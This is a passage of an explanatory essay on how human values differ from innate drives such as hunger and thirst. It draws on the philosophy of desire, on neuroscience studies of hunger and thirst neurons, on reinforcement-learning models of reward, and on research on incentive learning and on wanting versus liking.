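# How human values differ from innate drives

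## What drives, desires and values are

People eat because they are hungry and drink because they are thirsty, as other animals do. They also keep promises, campaign on behalf of strangers and leave religions, because they have come to think some things good and others not worth doing. Philosophers disagree about how different these two kinds of motive are. Some hold that values are a separate source of action, while others hold that they are innate drives that learning and thought have reshaped over several steps.

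Drives and values can motivate a person at the same time. For example, a woman at her office at six in the evening is hungry because she has eaten nothing since breakfast. She also wants a cigarette, though she gave up smoking a month ago and wishes the craving would go away. But she has promised to help a colleague finish a funding application that night, and she believes in keeping promises.

Her hunger is the product of an innate drive, a mechanism built by the genome that monitors a condition such as body water or stored energy and prompts behaviour when that condition is off target. In *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire* (2023), the philosopher Mohan Matthen makes much the same distinction between the mechanism and its product. He calls the system that tracks the body's need for food "appetite", and argues that the hunger it generates is simply a desire to eat. He classes hunger as a bodily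 urge, along with thirst, sleepiness, fatigue and the urge to empty the bladder.

Desire is the broadest of the terms. It covers any state that disposes a person to bring something about, whether or not the person approves of it, so the woman desires to eat a meal, to smoke a cigarette and to keep her promise. The everyday meaning is narrower. Few people would say that a patient desires a root canal, but a patient who books one because the tooth needs it desires it in the broad sense, since he is disposed to have the treatment. *Desire and Motivation*, an entry in the online philosophy index PhilPapers, notes that philosophers often use the word for any mental state that motivates.

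The most widely held theory of desire is based on action. It usually says that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) explains why belief is included: if any disposition to bring something about were a desire, a woman who tends to stutter would desire to stutter. Other theories tie desire to pleasure, to the appearance of goodness or to the direction of a person's attention. Some philosophers complain that the action-based definition is too wide, because a judgement about what is good can also move a person to act and would then be grouped with cravings. They have a point, but the wide definition leaves open where a desire came from and whether the person is glad to have it, which are the matters in dispute.

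A value is something a person regards as good or worth pursuing. Keeping promises is one of the woman's values, but smoking no longer is. People can value things that are worthless or harmful, so the word "valuable" is best kept for what is in fact good. Valuing is the attitude she has towards keeping promises. Philosophers dispute what that attitude consists in. Some take it to be a special kind of desire, others a judgement or a form of caring. It cannot be just any desire, because she desires the cigarette without valuing it.

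People value some things finally, or for their own sake, and others instrumentally, as a means to something else. Someone can value the same thing in both ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which uses "intrinsic" for the first kind of value, gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well both for the child's own sake and because he would lose sleep if the child did badly. There are also in-between cases, in which an act is an instance of something a person values. When someone holds back from shouting at a drunk in the street because he wants to be tolerant, his restraint is an instance of tolerance rather than a means to being tolerant later. The woman's staying late may be a similar case, since it is one way of keeping her word, which she values for its own sake, though she may also hope that the colleague will help her next month.

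### A distinction between fixed and revisable motives

Michele Campolo, who writes mostly about AI alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), gave a short version of the distinction between drives and values in *On value in humans, other animals, and AI* (2023). This version rests on three claims about mental content, which is whatever a person perceives, feels or thinks of.

One claim is that human mental content can be abstract. People perceive the world as objects, such as rocks, and can combine these in their minds into scenes they have never seen. They also form ideas that nobody can see or touch, such as those of mathematics, religion and ethics, by sorting, generalising and abstracting.

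Another is that some mental content drives behaviour, by which Campolo means that it changes what a person is acting for. Strong hunger does this, and it can override other aims for a while. The sight of an obstacle on a path does not count, because it changes how a walker gets to her destination but seldom changes the destination. People need not be aware of what drives them. Someone who is thirsty may reach for a glass of water without noticing the thirst.

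The distinction between values and drives rests on the claim that experience and reflection change part of what motivates behaviour. Reflection here means thinking deliberately about what is worth wanting or doing, and checking it against one's other beliefs and values. Campolo treats hunger and thirst as fixed. Barring a drastic change to body or mind, a person will feel hungry, and act on it, nearly every day of her life. The revisable part is whatever a person recognises as good, worth doing or better than the alternatives.

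Three examples illustrate the revisable side. A philosopher learns and thinks more about ethics, adjusts her beliefs about what is good and acts on them. A religious man comes to see the concept of God as inconsistent with everything else he knows and stops valuing prayer. Someone considers what seems worth buying, writes a shopping list and buys what is on it.

These examples vary in strength. The shopper may have had the same aims before, such as feeding a family cheaply, and only worked out how to meet them, in which case what she values for its own sake hasn't changed. The man who stops praying is harder to judge, since he may have lost a belief but kept his values. The philosopher is the clearest example, provided that her new view concerns what is good in itself and not just how to achieve it. As illustrations, all three make it plausible that thinking can change what people pursue,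 but they don't show how often it does.

Campolo also sketches how a person gets from feelings to values. Frequent experience of pleasure and pain leads people to class things as good or bad for themselves, and a mixture of empathy, generalisation and reflection then leads them to the idea of what is good or bad for others. That would explain why most people see an enormous difference between increasing the world's happiness and increasing its suffering, but hardly any between collecting coins and collecting stamps. Campolo describes the same process in *Free agents* (December 2023). Evolution fixes a person's initial evaluation of the world, which the person experiences as things feeling good, bad or neutral, and reasoning revises it over time. If this is right, values have inherited origins even when their present content is nothing like a drive.

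### Three contrasts within the distinction

Hunger and the philosopher's view of ethics differ in origin, in content and in what changes them. Hunger is inherited, concerns the state of the body, and arises from lack of food. The philosopher acquired her view, which is about something abstract and changes when she meets a good argument. These differences are better treated separately, though they are easy to mistake for a single difference because they occur together in these two cases.

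A motive may be innate or acquired. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that desires for pleasure, gentle touch, food and water may be innate, whereas a man's desire for the Columbus Blue Jackets, an ice hockey team, to win is clearly not. He may still want the win for its own sake, which would make his desire a final one. Final desires can therefore be acquired, and they need not be noble.

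The hockey fan also doesn't fit neatly into the contrast by content, in which drives concern conditions of the body and values concern abstract ideas. A team's success is neither a bodily condition nor very abstract. The same is true of much else that people care about, including the welfare of particular friends and children.

Philosophers have focused most on what changes a motive. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel separated unmotivated desires from motivated ones. An unmotivated desire, as Adrian Piper explains in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, comes over a person. Hunger is caused by lack of food, but the hungry person did not reason her way to it. A motivated desire results from an earlier psychological event. For example, a pang of hunger, together with the belief that there is no food in the house, produces a desire to go shopping. Charles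 Pigden, in *A Niggle at Nagel*, attacks the argument Nagel builds on this distinction but finds the distinction itself usable. He treats unmotivated desires as the starting points of deliberation and motivated ones as its results. He also notes that a desire can be a starting point in one piece of reasoning and a conclusion in another. A person may start from the wish for a good time tonight and reason her way to the cinema, yet she may want the good time only because she has already concluded that it would lift her gloom.

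T. M. Scanlon, another American philosopher, made a related distinction using the idea of judgement-sensitive attitudes, which *Desires, Motives, and Reasons* (Copp and Sobel, 2002) examines in detail. An ideally rational person comes to have such an attitude when she judges that there is sufficient reason for it, and loses it when she judges that there is not. Beliefs and intentions are the standard examples. If the colleague at the office says that the application can wait until Monday, the woman's intention to stay late disappears. Hunger does not work like this. Matthen imagines being a hungry examiner at one o'clock, with a doctoral examination about to begin and no time for lunch. He sees a compelling reason not to eat, and does not eat, but he still wants to.

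Scanlon's test is about an ideally rational person, and real people fall short of that. A man who has given up his religion may still feel for years that he ought to pray. So the fact that a motive outlives the reasons for it does not show that it is a drive. Copp and Sobel also find it unclear whether Scanlon means that responsiveness to reasons is part of what these attitudes are, or only that a rational person's attitudes would in fact respond. *Desire, Judgment, and Reason* (2007), an article in *The Journal of Ethics*, explores the view that all motivation involves desire but that desires can themselves be rationally assessed. On that view, it would be a mistake to treat desires in general like hunger, as unresponsive to reasons.

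Four motives show how the contrasts combine.

| Motive | Origin | Content | What changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | Inherited | A bodily condition | Going without food; eating |
| Craving for nicotine | Acquired | A bodily condition | Going without nicotine; smoking |
| Compassion for a child | Probably inherited, at least in part | Another person's welfare | The child's distress or relief; also reasons and experience |
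| Commitment to justice | Acquired, perhaps from inherited beginnings | An abstract idea | Reasons and experience |

Hunger and the commitment to justice fall at opposite ends, as Campolo's distinction suggests, but the craving for nicotine fits the distinction less well. People crave nicotine only after they have had some, so the motive is acquired. Yet it resembles hunger: it builds up with abstinence, a cigarette relieves it, and knowing that smoking causes lung cancer does not make it go away. Smokers also need not value what they crave. Matthen cites Richard Holton and Kent Berridge, who say that addicts crave their drugs without liking them and may see nothing good in them. Their claim is about addiction in general, and many smokers do enjoy cigarettes. Still, one smoker who sees nothing good in smoking is enough to show that an acquired motive need not be a value.

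A motive can be at least partly inherited, and a person can still value what it aims at. Compassion is an example. *Free agents* counts empathy among the biases that evolution gave humans, and a parent who hears a child crying goes to help without first needing a reason. Yet few parents regard this concern as an urge they would like to be rid of, and they think the child's welfare matters.

Reasons may also affect how far compassion extends. Some people now worry about the suffering of wild snakes and insects, even though these animals provoke instinctive aversion. In a later forum comment, Campolo uses this case to argue that concern for others relies heavily on the capacity to reason and generalise, as well as on evolved empathy. Campolo thinks people who lost their empathy would find it harder to care about anyone but would not stop caring completely. The case does not establish this conjecture,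 because the people who worry about snakes and insects still have their empathy.

Knowing where a motive came from is therefore not enough to tell whether the person values its object, and knowing its origin and content is not enough to tell whether reasons can change it. The later sections cover the evidence for each contrast separately, using the physiology of drives to examine what people inherit, studies of learning to examine how they come to want things that no drive is about, and research on reflection and experience to examine what makes their values change.

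## How hunger, thirst and other innate drives work

Innate drives are part of homeostasis, the regulation by which a living body keeps conditions such as temperature, blood sugar and water content within narrow limits. The body does some of this without any behaviour. When a person runs short of water, for example, her kidneys make less urine. But they can only save water, so she has to drink to replace what she has lost, and thirst gets her to do this.

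### Thirst, from deficit to satiation

Thirst responds mainly to the concentration of the blood, which rises above its target when a person sweats or eats salty food. In *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking*, Zimmerman, Lin and colleagues (2016) recorded from neurons in the mouse subfornical organ, a small brain structure that samples the blood. Injecting salt made the neurons more active, and stronger solutions had a larger effect. The same neurons also responded to falls in blood volume and blood pressure.

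This activity makes the animal drink. The researchers kept mice without water overnight and then used light to silence the neurons, which had been engineered to be light-sensitive. The mice did not drink until the light went off, and then started within about two minutes on average. Switching the neurons on made mice that had already drunk their fill drink voraciously.

Thirst ends well before the water has diluted the blood. In mice, the activity of thirst neurons began to fall at the first lick and had dropped sharply within a minute. The mice stopped drinking when this activity was back to normal, but five minutes after they got water, their blood was still as concentrated as before.

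Something about water in the mouth or throat must therefore quieten the thirst neurons. Seeing water or licking an empty bottle had no effect. Strong salt water quietened the neurons at first, but their activity climbed again after about a minute, which suggests that a slower signal, perhaps from the gut, carries information about what the animal has swallowed. Cold metal in the mouth quietened them even without water, which may be why sucking ice relieves thirst. Eating activated them before the food had changed the blood, which would explain why animals do much of their drinking at meals.

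The early end to thirst is at least partly learned, although it looks like a built-in reflex. In *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation*, Liu, Namkung and colleagues (2026) used sham drinking, in which an animal drinks but its body does not absorb the water. Sham drinking still quietened the thirst neurons in proportion to the amount drunk, and the effect lasted for tens of minutes after the drinking stopped. But it faded with repeated sham drinking. The animals had evidently learned that a mouthful of water brings relief later, and they unlearned it when the relief stopped coming.

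### Hunger neurons

Hunger depends heavily on AgRP neurons, which are named after a protein they make. These neurons lie in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that regulates many bodily conditions. Hormones that reflect the body's energy supply raise or lower their activity. When researchers switch these neurons on, well-fed mice eat voraciously, and when researchers destroy them, mice stop eating.

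The hunger neurons quieten even earlier than the thirst neurons do. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, gave mice a pellet of ordinary food after an overnight fast. The signal from the hunger neurons fell by 37 per cent within five minutes, and 96 per cent of the drop came before the first bite. The signal fell the first time the researchers tested each mouse, so the response needed no training in the experiment. A rubber stopper of about the same size had little effect. Peanut butter had a larger effect than the pellet, and it quietened the neurons even in mice that had not fasted.

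The early drop lasts only if the animal goes on to eat. Part of it may come from neurons that normally excite the hunger neurons. *A hypothalamic circuit for anticipating future changes in energy balance* reports that the activity of these excitatory neurons falls within seconds of food appearing and then recovers, whereas the hunger neurons stay quiet for at least tens of minutes after a meal. Signals from the gut take over once food arrives there. Scientific American quotes Zachary Knight, whose laboratory ran several of these experiments, as saying "the logic is very similar in both systems": a fast signal from the mouth or throat gives an estimate, and a slower one from the gut confirms it.

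Why does a mouse eat if its hunger neurons fall quiet before the first bite? The neurons' activity may be unpleasant, and animals may learn to seek whatever ends it. Betley, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, tested this by giving well-fed mice two flavours of calorie-free gel and activating the hunger neurons while they ate one of them. The mice came to like that flavour less. Hungry mice came to prefer a flavour they had eaten while the researchers silenced the neurons, and a chamber where the researchers had silenced them. Mice also learned to avoid things associated with the activation of their thirst neurons.

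In another test, Betley and colleagues kept the hunger neurons active throughout each session, so eating could not reduce their activity. Well-fed mice at first pressed a lever for food as eagerly as hungry ones. Over 15 sessions, they came to press almost as little as mice without stimulation, although they still ate freely when they didn't have to work for food. They apparently worked less because the food brought no relief. The unpleasantness seems mild, though, since mice never learned to press a lever just to switch the neurons off.

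*Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* describes experiments in which researchers activated these neurons in mice before food was available and then stopped. The mice came to prefer the food that followed, and after a single trial they overate it. These findings are compatible with Betley's because Betley's experiments measured the neurons' effect while they were active, and these measured what remained afterwards. Hunger may be unpleasant while it lasts and still make the next meal more rewarding.

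### Drive reduction as a theory of reward

The idea that animals learn to do whatever relieves a need is much older than these recordings. The American psychologist Clark Hull made it the centre of a theory of behaviour in 1943. Hull used "drive" for the strength of a need at a given moment, here called the drive level, and proposed that

tendency to act = drive level × habit strength

Habit strength is how firmly an animal has learned a response in a particular situation. It grows when the response reduces the drive. The formula multiplies habit strength by drive, so the tendency to respond is zero if either is zero. A rat that has just eaten its fill will not run a maze for food even if it knows the maze perfectly, and likewise a starving rat has no tendency to run to the left until it has learned to.

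Two findings from around 1950 were evidence against the theory. Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby showed that hungry rats would learn to get saccharin, which tastes sweet but contains no calories and so cannot relieve a shortage of energy. Harry Harlow and colleagues gave rhesus monkeys a mechanical puzzle made of hooks, pins and hasps, and the monkeys learned to take it apart without a food reward. The saccharin result could mean that animals misjudge what they are eating. The puzzle result is harder to reconcile with the theory, because it isn't clear what bodily need the monkeys could have thought they were meeting.

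Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, revived drive reduction in a more precise form. They treat the body's state as a point in a space that has one dimension for each monitored condition. The drive level *D* measures how far the point lies from the target, and reward is the amount by which an outcome reduces it:

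*D* = (|target₁ − state₁|ⁿ + |target₂ − state₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

reward = *D* before − *D* after

The numbers *n* and *m* determine how steeply the drive level rises with a deficit and how several deficits combine. Keramati and Gutkin argue that *n* should be larger than *m*, and *m* larger than 1. If *n* is 4 and *m* is 2, a single deficit produces a drive level equal to the squared distance from the target. Suppose the target for stored energy is 100 and everything else is on target. A meal that takes a hungry animal from 70 to 80 reduces the drive level from 30² to 20², so the reward is 900 − 400 = 500. The same meal gives a reward of only 100 if it takes the animal from 90 to 100.

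| Change in stored energy | Water | *D* before | *D* after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 to 80 | On target | 900 | 400 | 500 |
| 90 to 100 | On target | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 100 to 110 | On target | 0 | 100 | −100 |
| 70 to 80 | 30 below target | 1,273 | 985 | 288 |

The formula makes food more rewarding to a hungry animal and makes overeating punishing. In the last row, the animal is also very thirsty, and the reward for the same meal drops from 500 to 288. This fits evidence that one strong need weakens the appeal of things that satisfy another.

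Keramati and Gutkin also prove that an animal that maximizes this reward keeps its body as close to its targets as possible, provided it weights sooner rewards more heavily than later ones. Without that weighting, a week of starvation followed by a feast would score the same as eating regularly, because the reward for recovering would cancel the punishment for declining.

The model also covers actions taken before a deficit exists. In an older experiment that Keramati and Gutkin simulate, researchers gave animals a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, and always presented the same cue beforehand. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. In the model, this response earns reward because it prevents a deviation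 from normal temperature, and an animal can learn it as it learns anything else.

To explain saccharin's appeal, Keramati and Gutkin suppose that an animal estimates from taste and smell what a food will do for its body. Reward depends on this estimate, and saccharin's sweetness makes it too high. The same assumption explains why thirsty animals will work for water in the mouth but not for water delivered straight to the stomach. But if animals can unlearn the link between a mouthful of water and relief, as Liu and colleagues found, they might also be expected to learn that saccharin does less for the body than its taste suggests. For saccharin to stay attractive, the estimate must be inborn or slow to correct.

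Relief from hunger may also be only one reason for eating. In a news release from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2015), Knight pointed out that people want dessert after dinner because it tastes good, which "doesn't require hunger at all". Experiments on mice support this distinction between hunger and pleasure in food. According to *Ventral pallidal GABAergic neurons control hedonic feeding and obesity*, activating neurons in the ventral pallidum, a region involved in reward, reliably made mice eat fatty food but made only 3 of 12 eat ordinary pellets. Activating the hunger neurons made them eat both. If pleasure in food has its own circuitry, saccharin can be rewarding even if the brain doesn't mistake it for a source of calories.

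None of this explains the behavior of Harlow's monkeys. Harlow proposed an additional drive to handle and explore things, which is plausible, but a theory is hard to refute if it adds a new drive for each result it can't explain. Drive reduction is best taken as a good account of how bodily needs produce reward, not of all motivation.

### How fixed drives are

The appetite for salt provides the clearest evidence about what is inborn. A rat on a normal diet never runs short of sodium, so it cannot learn what to do about a shortage. Yet *Parallels and Overlap*, a review of how bodily needs affect the brain's reward system, describes animals that drink strong salt solution at once when they first run short of sodium, even if they have never encountered the solution before.

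Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, showed that the inborn appetite for salt can also change an animal's response to something it has learned to avoid. Whenever a metal lever appeared, the researchers squirted a solution as salty as the Dead Sea into rats' mouths through a tube. The rats found the taste disgusting and learned to turn away from the lever, some pressing themselves against the opposite wall. They approached and nibbled a different lever that signalled sugar.

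After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic sodium deficiency. The next day they presented the salt lever without any salt. The first time it appeared, the rats went to it and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it, even though they had only ever found the salt solution disgusting. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever did not change, and they went on ignoring a third lever that predicted nothing, so the injections had not simply made them more active. Once their sodium was back to normal, the salt lever lost much of its appeal.

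The rats had had only bad experiences with the lever, so a stored record of its past reward cannot explain why they approached it. They must have learned that the lever signalled salt, and their need for salt then made it attractive. Keramati and Gutkin's model can produce the same result, but only in a version that stores which outcome follows a cue and recalculates the reward from the body's current state.

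The body's needs also change how things taste. In the same experiment, the rats showed signs of pleasure at the salt itself while they were salt-deficient. Berridge's *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes this as a general pattern in which food is more pleasant when we are hungry, water when we are thirsty and warmth when we are cold. The things a drive makes attractive therefore change from hour to hour, although the mechanism stays the same.

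Drives also vary in strength over longer periods. *Altered responses to ghrelin and food cues in AgRP neurons* reports that in late pregnancy and while nursing, when mice eat larger meals, their hunger neurons quieten less at the sight and taste of food. Experience can also change a drive's strength. Greenwood, Greenwood and colleagues (2014) found in *Salt Appetite Is Reduced by a Single Experience of Drinking Hypertonic Saline* that one day of drinking very salty water lowered rats' later appetite for salt.

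### Appetite drugs

Drugs such as semaglutide and tirzepatide, which doctors prescribe for diabetes and obesity, provide striking recent evidence that a drive's strength can change in people. Both imitate GLP-1, a hormone the gut releases after a meal, and tirzepatide also imitates GIP, another gut hormone.

These hormones affect the hunger neurons. McMorrow, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Incretin receptor agonism rapidly inhibits AgRP neurons to suppress food intake*, injected mice with fast-acting drugs that mimic GLP-1 and GIP. Each drug quietened the neurons, and the two together quietened them more. Reactivating the neurons with light restored only some of the mice's appetite, so the neurons are probably one of several routes by which the drugs work. The drugs also appear to do more than strengthen a natural signal, because blocking the mice's own GLP-1 did not stop nutrients in the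 stomach from quietening the neurons.

People on incretin drugs eat considerably less. *Nutrition Strategies for Next‐Generation Incretin Therapies* summarises a trial by Heise and colleagues, who randomly assigned 117 people with type 2 diabetes to tirzepatide, semaglutide or a placebo and served them a buffet lunch at intervals. By week 28, those on tirzepatide had cut their lunch by about 310 kilocalories relative to the placebo group. The researchers gave no dietary advice or counselling, so persuasion is unlikely to explain the drop. *A Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis of Malnutrition and Metabolic Failure* reports that tirzepatide also lowered people's preferences in 10 of 12 categories of food, especially fatty and sugary ones.

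Many patients also say they think about food less. Nautilus' *Food Noise Goes Quiet with GLP-1s* describes Staci Klemmer, who thought about food from waking until bedtime, even when she was full, until her first dose of semaglutide stopped the thoughts. Researchers call such persistent, intrusive thoughts "food noise". Pennington Biomedical (2026) announced a study of 417 adults on a weight-management programme. In a month, food noise fell by about 4 points on a 20-point scale among people who started a GLP-1 drug, and by about 1 point among people who followed a programme without one.

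This comparison is weaker evidence than the lunch trial because the researchers did not assign people to the drug at random, those who took it started with more food noise, and the company that runs the programme paid for the study. A survey of 1,000 American adults found that current and former users of GLP-1 drugs were about 50 per cent more likely than others to report frequent food noise. The survey's researchers suggest, in HealthDay's *Constant 'Food Noise' Plagues 1 In 5 Americans* (2026), that users may have become more alert to it. People with more food noise may also be more likely to seek the drugs. *Food Noise in Obesity*, a review, points out that no one has found a hormone or pattern of brain activity that corresponds specifically to food noise. It is well established that the drugs reduce eating, but not how much they affect people's thoughts.

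Drugs such as tirzepatide weaken hunger without giving anyone a reason to eat less. A patient on tirzepatide may want less lunch without having changed her mind about anything. Matthen's hungry examiner, by contrast, still wanted lunch despite having an excellent reason to skip it. Reasons can still affect hunger indirectly. For example, a woman who concludes that she spends too much of her life thinking about food might ask her doctor for the drug. But it is the drug that weakens her appetite, and it would have the same effect on someone who had never considered the matter.

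Campolo's claim that hunger and thirst are fixed is therefore right about the regulating circuit, but wrong if it means that the resulting desires are fixed too. The neurons that detect a shortage and prompt an animal to correct it are in place before the animal has learned what will help, and none of these experiments replaced them with a circuit for something else. But how strongly an animal wants to eat depends on hormones, drugs and the state of its body, and which foods and signals attract it also depends on what it has learned.

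## How learning makes people want things no drive is about

Hunger can make a person want bread, but no innate drive is about money, exam results or world peace. Explanations of how people come to want such things usually begin with simple learning. An object that means nothing to a newborn can become attractive if it regularly comes before something that meets a need.

This learning depends on reward, a brain signal that strengthens whatever thoughts and actions came just before it. In *Social drives 1* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes separates this signal from the things that cause it. Eating cheese probably causes several rewards in a hungry mouse's brain, but the cheese itself is not a reward in his sense. Keramati and Gutkin's drive reduction is one theory of how large these signals are.

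### How wanting spreads from juice to a token

Suppose an animal receives a token and, a moment later, a sip of juice. Temporal-difference learning, a method from computer science that neuroscientists also use as a model of the brain, explains how the token comes to matter. The animal holds a forecast of future reward for each state it passes through, and corrects that forecast when it moves on to the next state:

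V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the state the animal is leaving, s′ is the state it enters, and r is the reward it receives on the way. V(s) is the animal's forecast of all the reward to come from s onwards. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets the weight of later reward relative to immediate reward. The part in square brackets is the prediction error, which is what the animal received plus what it now expects, minus what it expected before. The learning rate α, also from 0 to 1, sets how much of this error the animal corrects. Researchers usually call V(s) the "value" of a state, but an animal can have a high forecast for something without regarding it as good.

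Suppose the juice produces a reward of 1, α is 0.5, γ is 1, and every forecast starts at 0. On the first trial, the token leads to the juice step, whose forecast is still 0, so the token's forecast does not change. Then the juice arrives, and the juice step's forecast moves halfway from 0 to 1. On the second trial, the juice step's forecast starts at 0.5, so the token's forecast moves halfway from 0 to 0.5. After three trials, the token's forecast is 0.5 and the juice step's is 0.875. From the fourth trial on, the experimenter gives no juice.

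| Trial | Juice | Token | Juice step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | No | 0.688 | 0.438 |
| 5 | No | 0.563 | 0.219 |
| 6 | No | 0.391 | 0.109 |
| 10 | No | 0.052 | 0.007 |

No reward arrives with the token itself. The token's forecast rises because the token leads to a step whose forecast has already risen, and the forecast for a sound that regularly came before the token would rise in the same way. When the juice stops, the token's forecast rises once more before it falls, because on the fourth trial the animal moves from the token to a step that it still expects to be good, and only then does the juice fail to arrive.

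The prediction error has a likely counterpart in the brain. In the example, the juice causes an error of 1 on the first trial but only 0.25 on the third, when the move from the token to the juice step causes an error of 0.5. The error is shifting from the juice towards what predicts it. Midbrain neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, behave much like this. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, call the resemblance striking but add that the theory has critics. Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024), in *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations*, point out that some of the rule's predictions conflict with experiments. Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, argue that learning depends on how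 much information a cue gives about the timing of reward, and not just on how often the two occur together. These researchers disagree about how the brain arrives at its forecasts, but none of them doubts that cues become attractive.

### Means that become ends

The rule leaves open whether the animal wants the token for its own sake or only as a way to get juice. Researchers can test this by making the juice worthless and seeing whether the animal still works for the token. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) reviews a similar experiment that Parkinson and colleagues ran with rats.

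In one experiment, rats first learned that a visual signal came before sugar water. The researchers then gave them sugar water together with lithium chloride, which makes rats sick, to make them dislike it. Finally, the rats got a lever that turned on the signal but delivered nothing to drink, and they still pressed it. Rigoli, a psychologist, concludes that they had come to want the signal for its own sake.

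A more modest reading is that the rats were acting on an out-of-date forecast, since the sickness spoiled the sugar water but gave them no occasion to revise their forecast for the signal. *The Addict in Us all* defends a stronger reading. It argues that if a rat's dopamine rises while it eats a certain food, the rat forms a lasting desire for that food without first believing that the food will bring some advantage. On this view, the rat wants the food for its own sake from the start. On both readings, the rats' wanting had outlasted what produced it.

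Wants may even depend less on a need the further removed they are from it. Rescorla taught rats that a visual signal came before food, and then that a tone came before the signal. After he devalued the food, the rats stopped responding to the signal but kept responding to the tone. Rigoli takes this to mean that the rats still treated the signal partly as a means to food, whereas the tone had become attractive in its own right. That would help to explain how a want several steps removed from hunger could persist after hunger is satisfied. But Rescorla measured automatic responses, and Rigoli notes that researchers have yet to test whether rats would work for the tone.

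### Incentive learning

An animal's needs can change faster than its forecasts. In the salt experiment by Robinson and Berridge, rats that needed salt approached the salt lever the first time they saw it in that state. The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found that goal-directed actions, which an animal performs for their results, adjust more slowly.

*Animal emotion* describes an experiment in which Balleine trained well-fed rats to press a lever for a food they had never eaten, then deprived some of them of food. During the test the lever delivered nothing, so the rats had to rely on what they already knew. The hungry rats pressed no more than the fed ones. Hunger increased pressing only in rats that had already eaten that food while hungry.

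The same is true of thirst. In *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992) trained 32 thirsty rats to press a lever for a flavoured drink. Before training, half the rats had tasted the drink while thirsty and half while sated with water. After training, the researchers let half of each group drink their fill of water, then counted how often the rats pressed the lever when it delivered nothing.

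| Tasted the drink before training while | State in the test | Presses, as a share of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Sated | Sated | 40% |
| Thirsty | Sated | 107% |
| Sated | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |

The sated rats that had only ever tasted the drink while thirsty kept pressing as if still thirsty. With eight rats in each group, the differences among the lower three rows were not statistically significant, but the drop to 40 per cent was. In a further experiment, the rats earned one drink with a lever and another with a chain. Once sated, they cut back on the action that earned the drink they had already tasted while sated. So they knew which action produced which drink, and were not just less energetic.

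Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational control of goal-directed action*, call this incentive learning. An animal learns what something is worth in a given state by experiencing it in that state. Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, report similar results for warmth and sex. They also cite a study in which food-deprived rat pups did not look for food unless they had previously eaten while hungry, so even seeking food when hungry seems to take some learning.

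Byrnes suggests in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024) that the salt-deprived rats needed no such learning because the salt lever appeared only eight seconds before the salt. Balleine's rats had to press a lever, walk to a food tray and push open a flap. Byrnes proposes that the brain's innate circuits receive specific predictions, such as that of a salty taste, only for the next few seconds, and that anything further off depends on a general forecast built from experience. In support of this, Balleine observed that rats trained while hungry kept pressing the lever when they were full but did not go on to open the flap.

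Dickinson had a similar experience in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, then drank too much wine that evening and vomited. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for more watermelon, and he felt sick only when he got close enough to see it on the stalls. He had already developed an aversion to watermelon, but his plan was still based on how much he had liked it the day before.

### Wanting without liking

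People usually enjoy what they want, but wanting and enjoying depend partly on different brain systems. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024), Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge recall that most researchers in the 1980s, including themselves, thought dopamine produced pleasure. Berridge tested this by watching the faces of rats, which lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human infants do.

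Berridge and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in two regions of rats' brains involved in motivation. The rats never again ate, drank or pursued anything of their own accord. Yet when the researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths, they licked their lips as usual, and they could still learn to dislike the taste. Stimulating the dopamine system made other rats pursue and eat more food without any more signs of enjoyment. Berridge concluded that dopamine is necessary for "wanting" but not for "liking". *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* explains that he puts "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish this pull from the kind of desire a person can think about and plan around.

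Evidence from people supports this. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who lack dopamine, rate the pleasantness of milkshakes normally even when they have become apathetic about pursuing such things. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for saline or another for a dose of cocaine too weak to feel. They said that both buttons were worthless and that they had pressed them equally often, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

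Liking and wanting still usually rise and fall together. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) points out that people who have eaten their fill of one food rate its pleasantness as zero and stop trying to get it. A single system for both could explain that result, but it could not easily explain the rats that enjoyed sugar but never sought it.

If Berridge is right, learning can make something more attractive to a person without making them enjoy it more or think better of it. Robinson and Berridge argue that this happens in addiction. In their account, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people more reactive, so reminders of the drug trigger stronger "wanting" even if the drug gives less pleasure than it once did.

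### Wanting an idea

An animal can see or taste tokens, levers and drinks, but nobody has seen world peace, so it cannot have come before a reward the way a token comes before juice. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes tries to explain how people can want it anyway.

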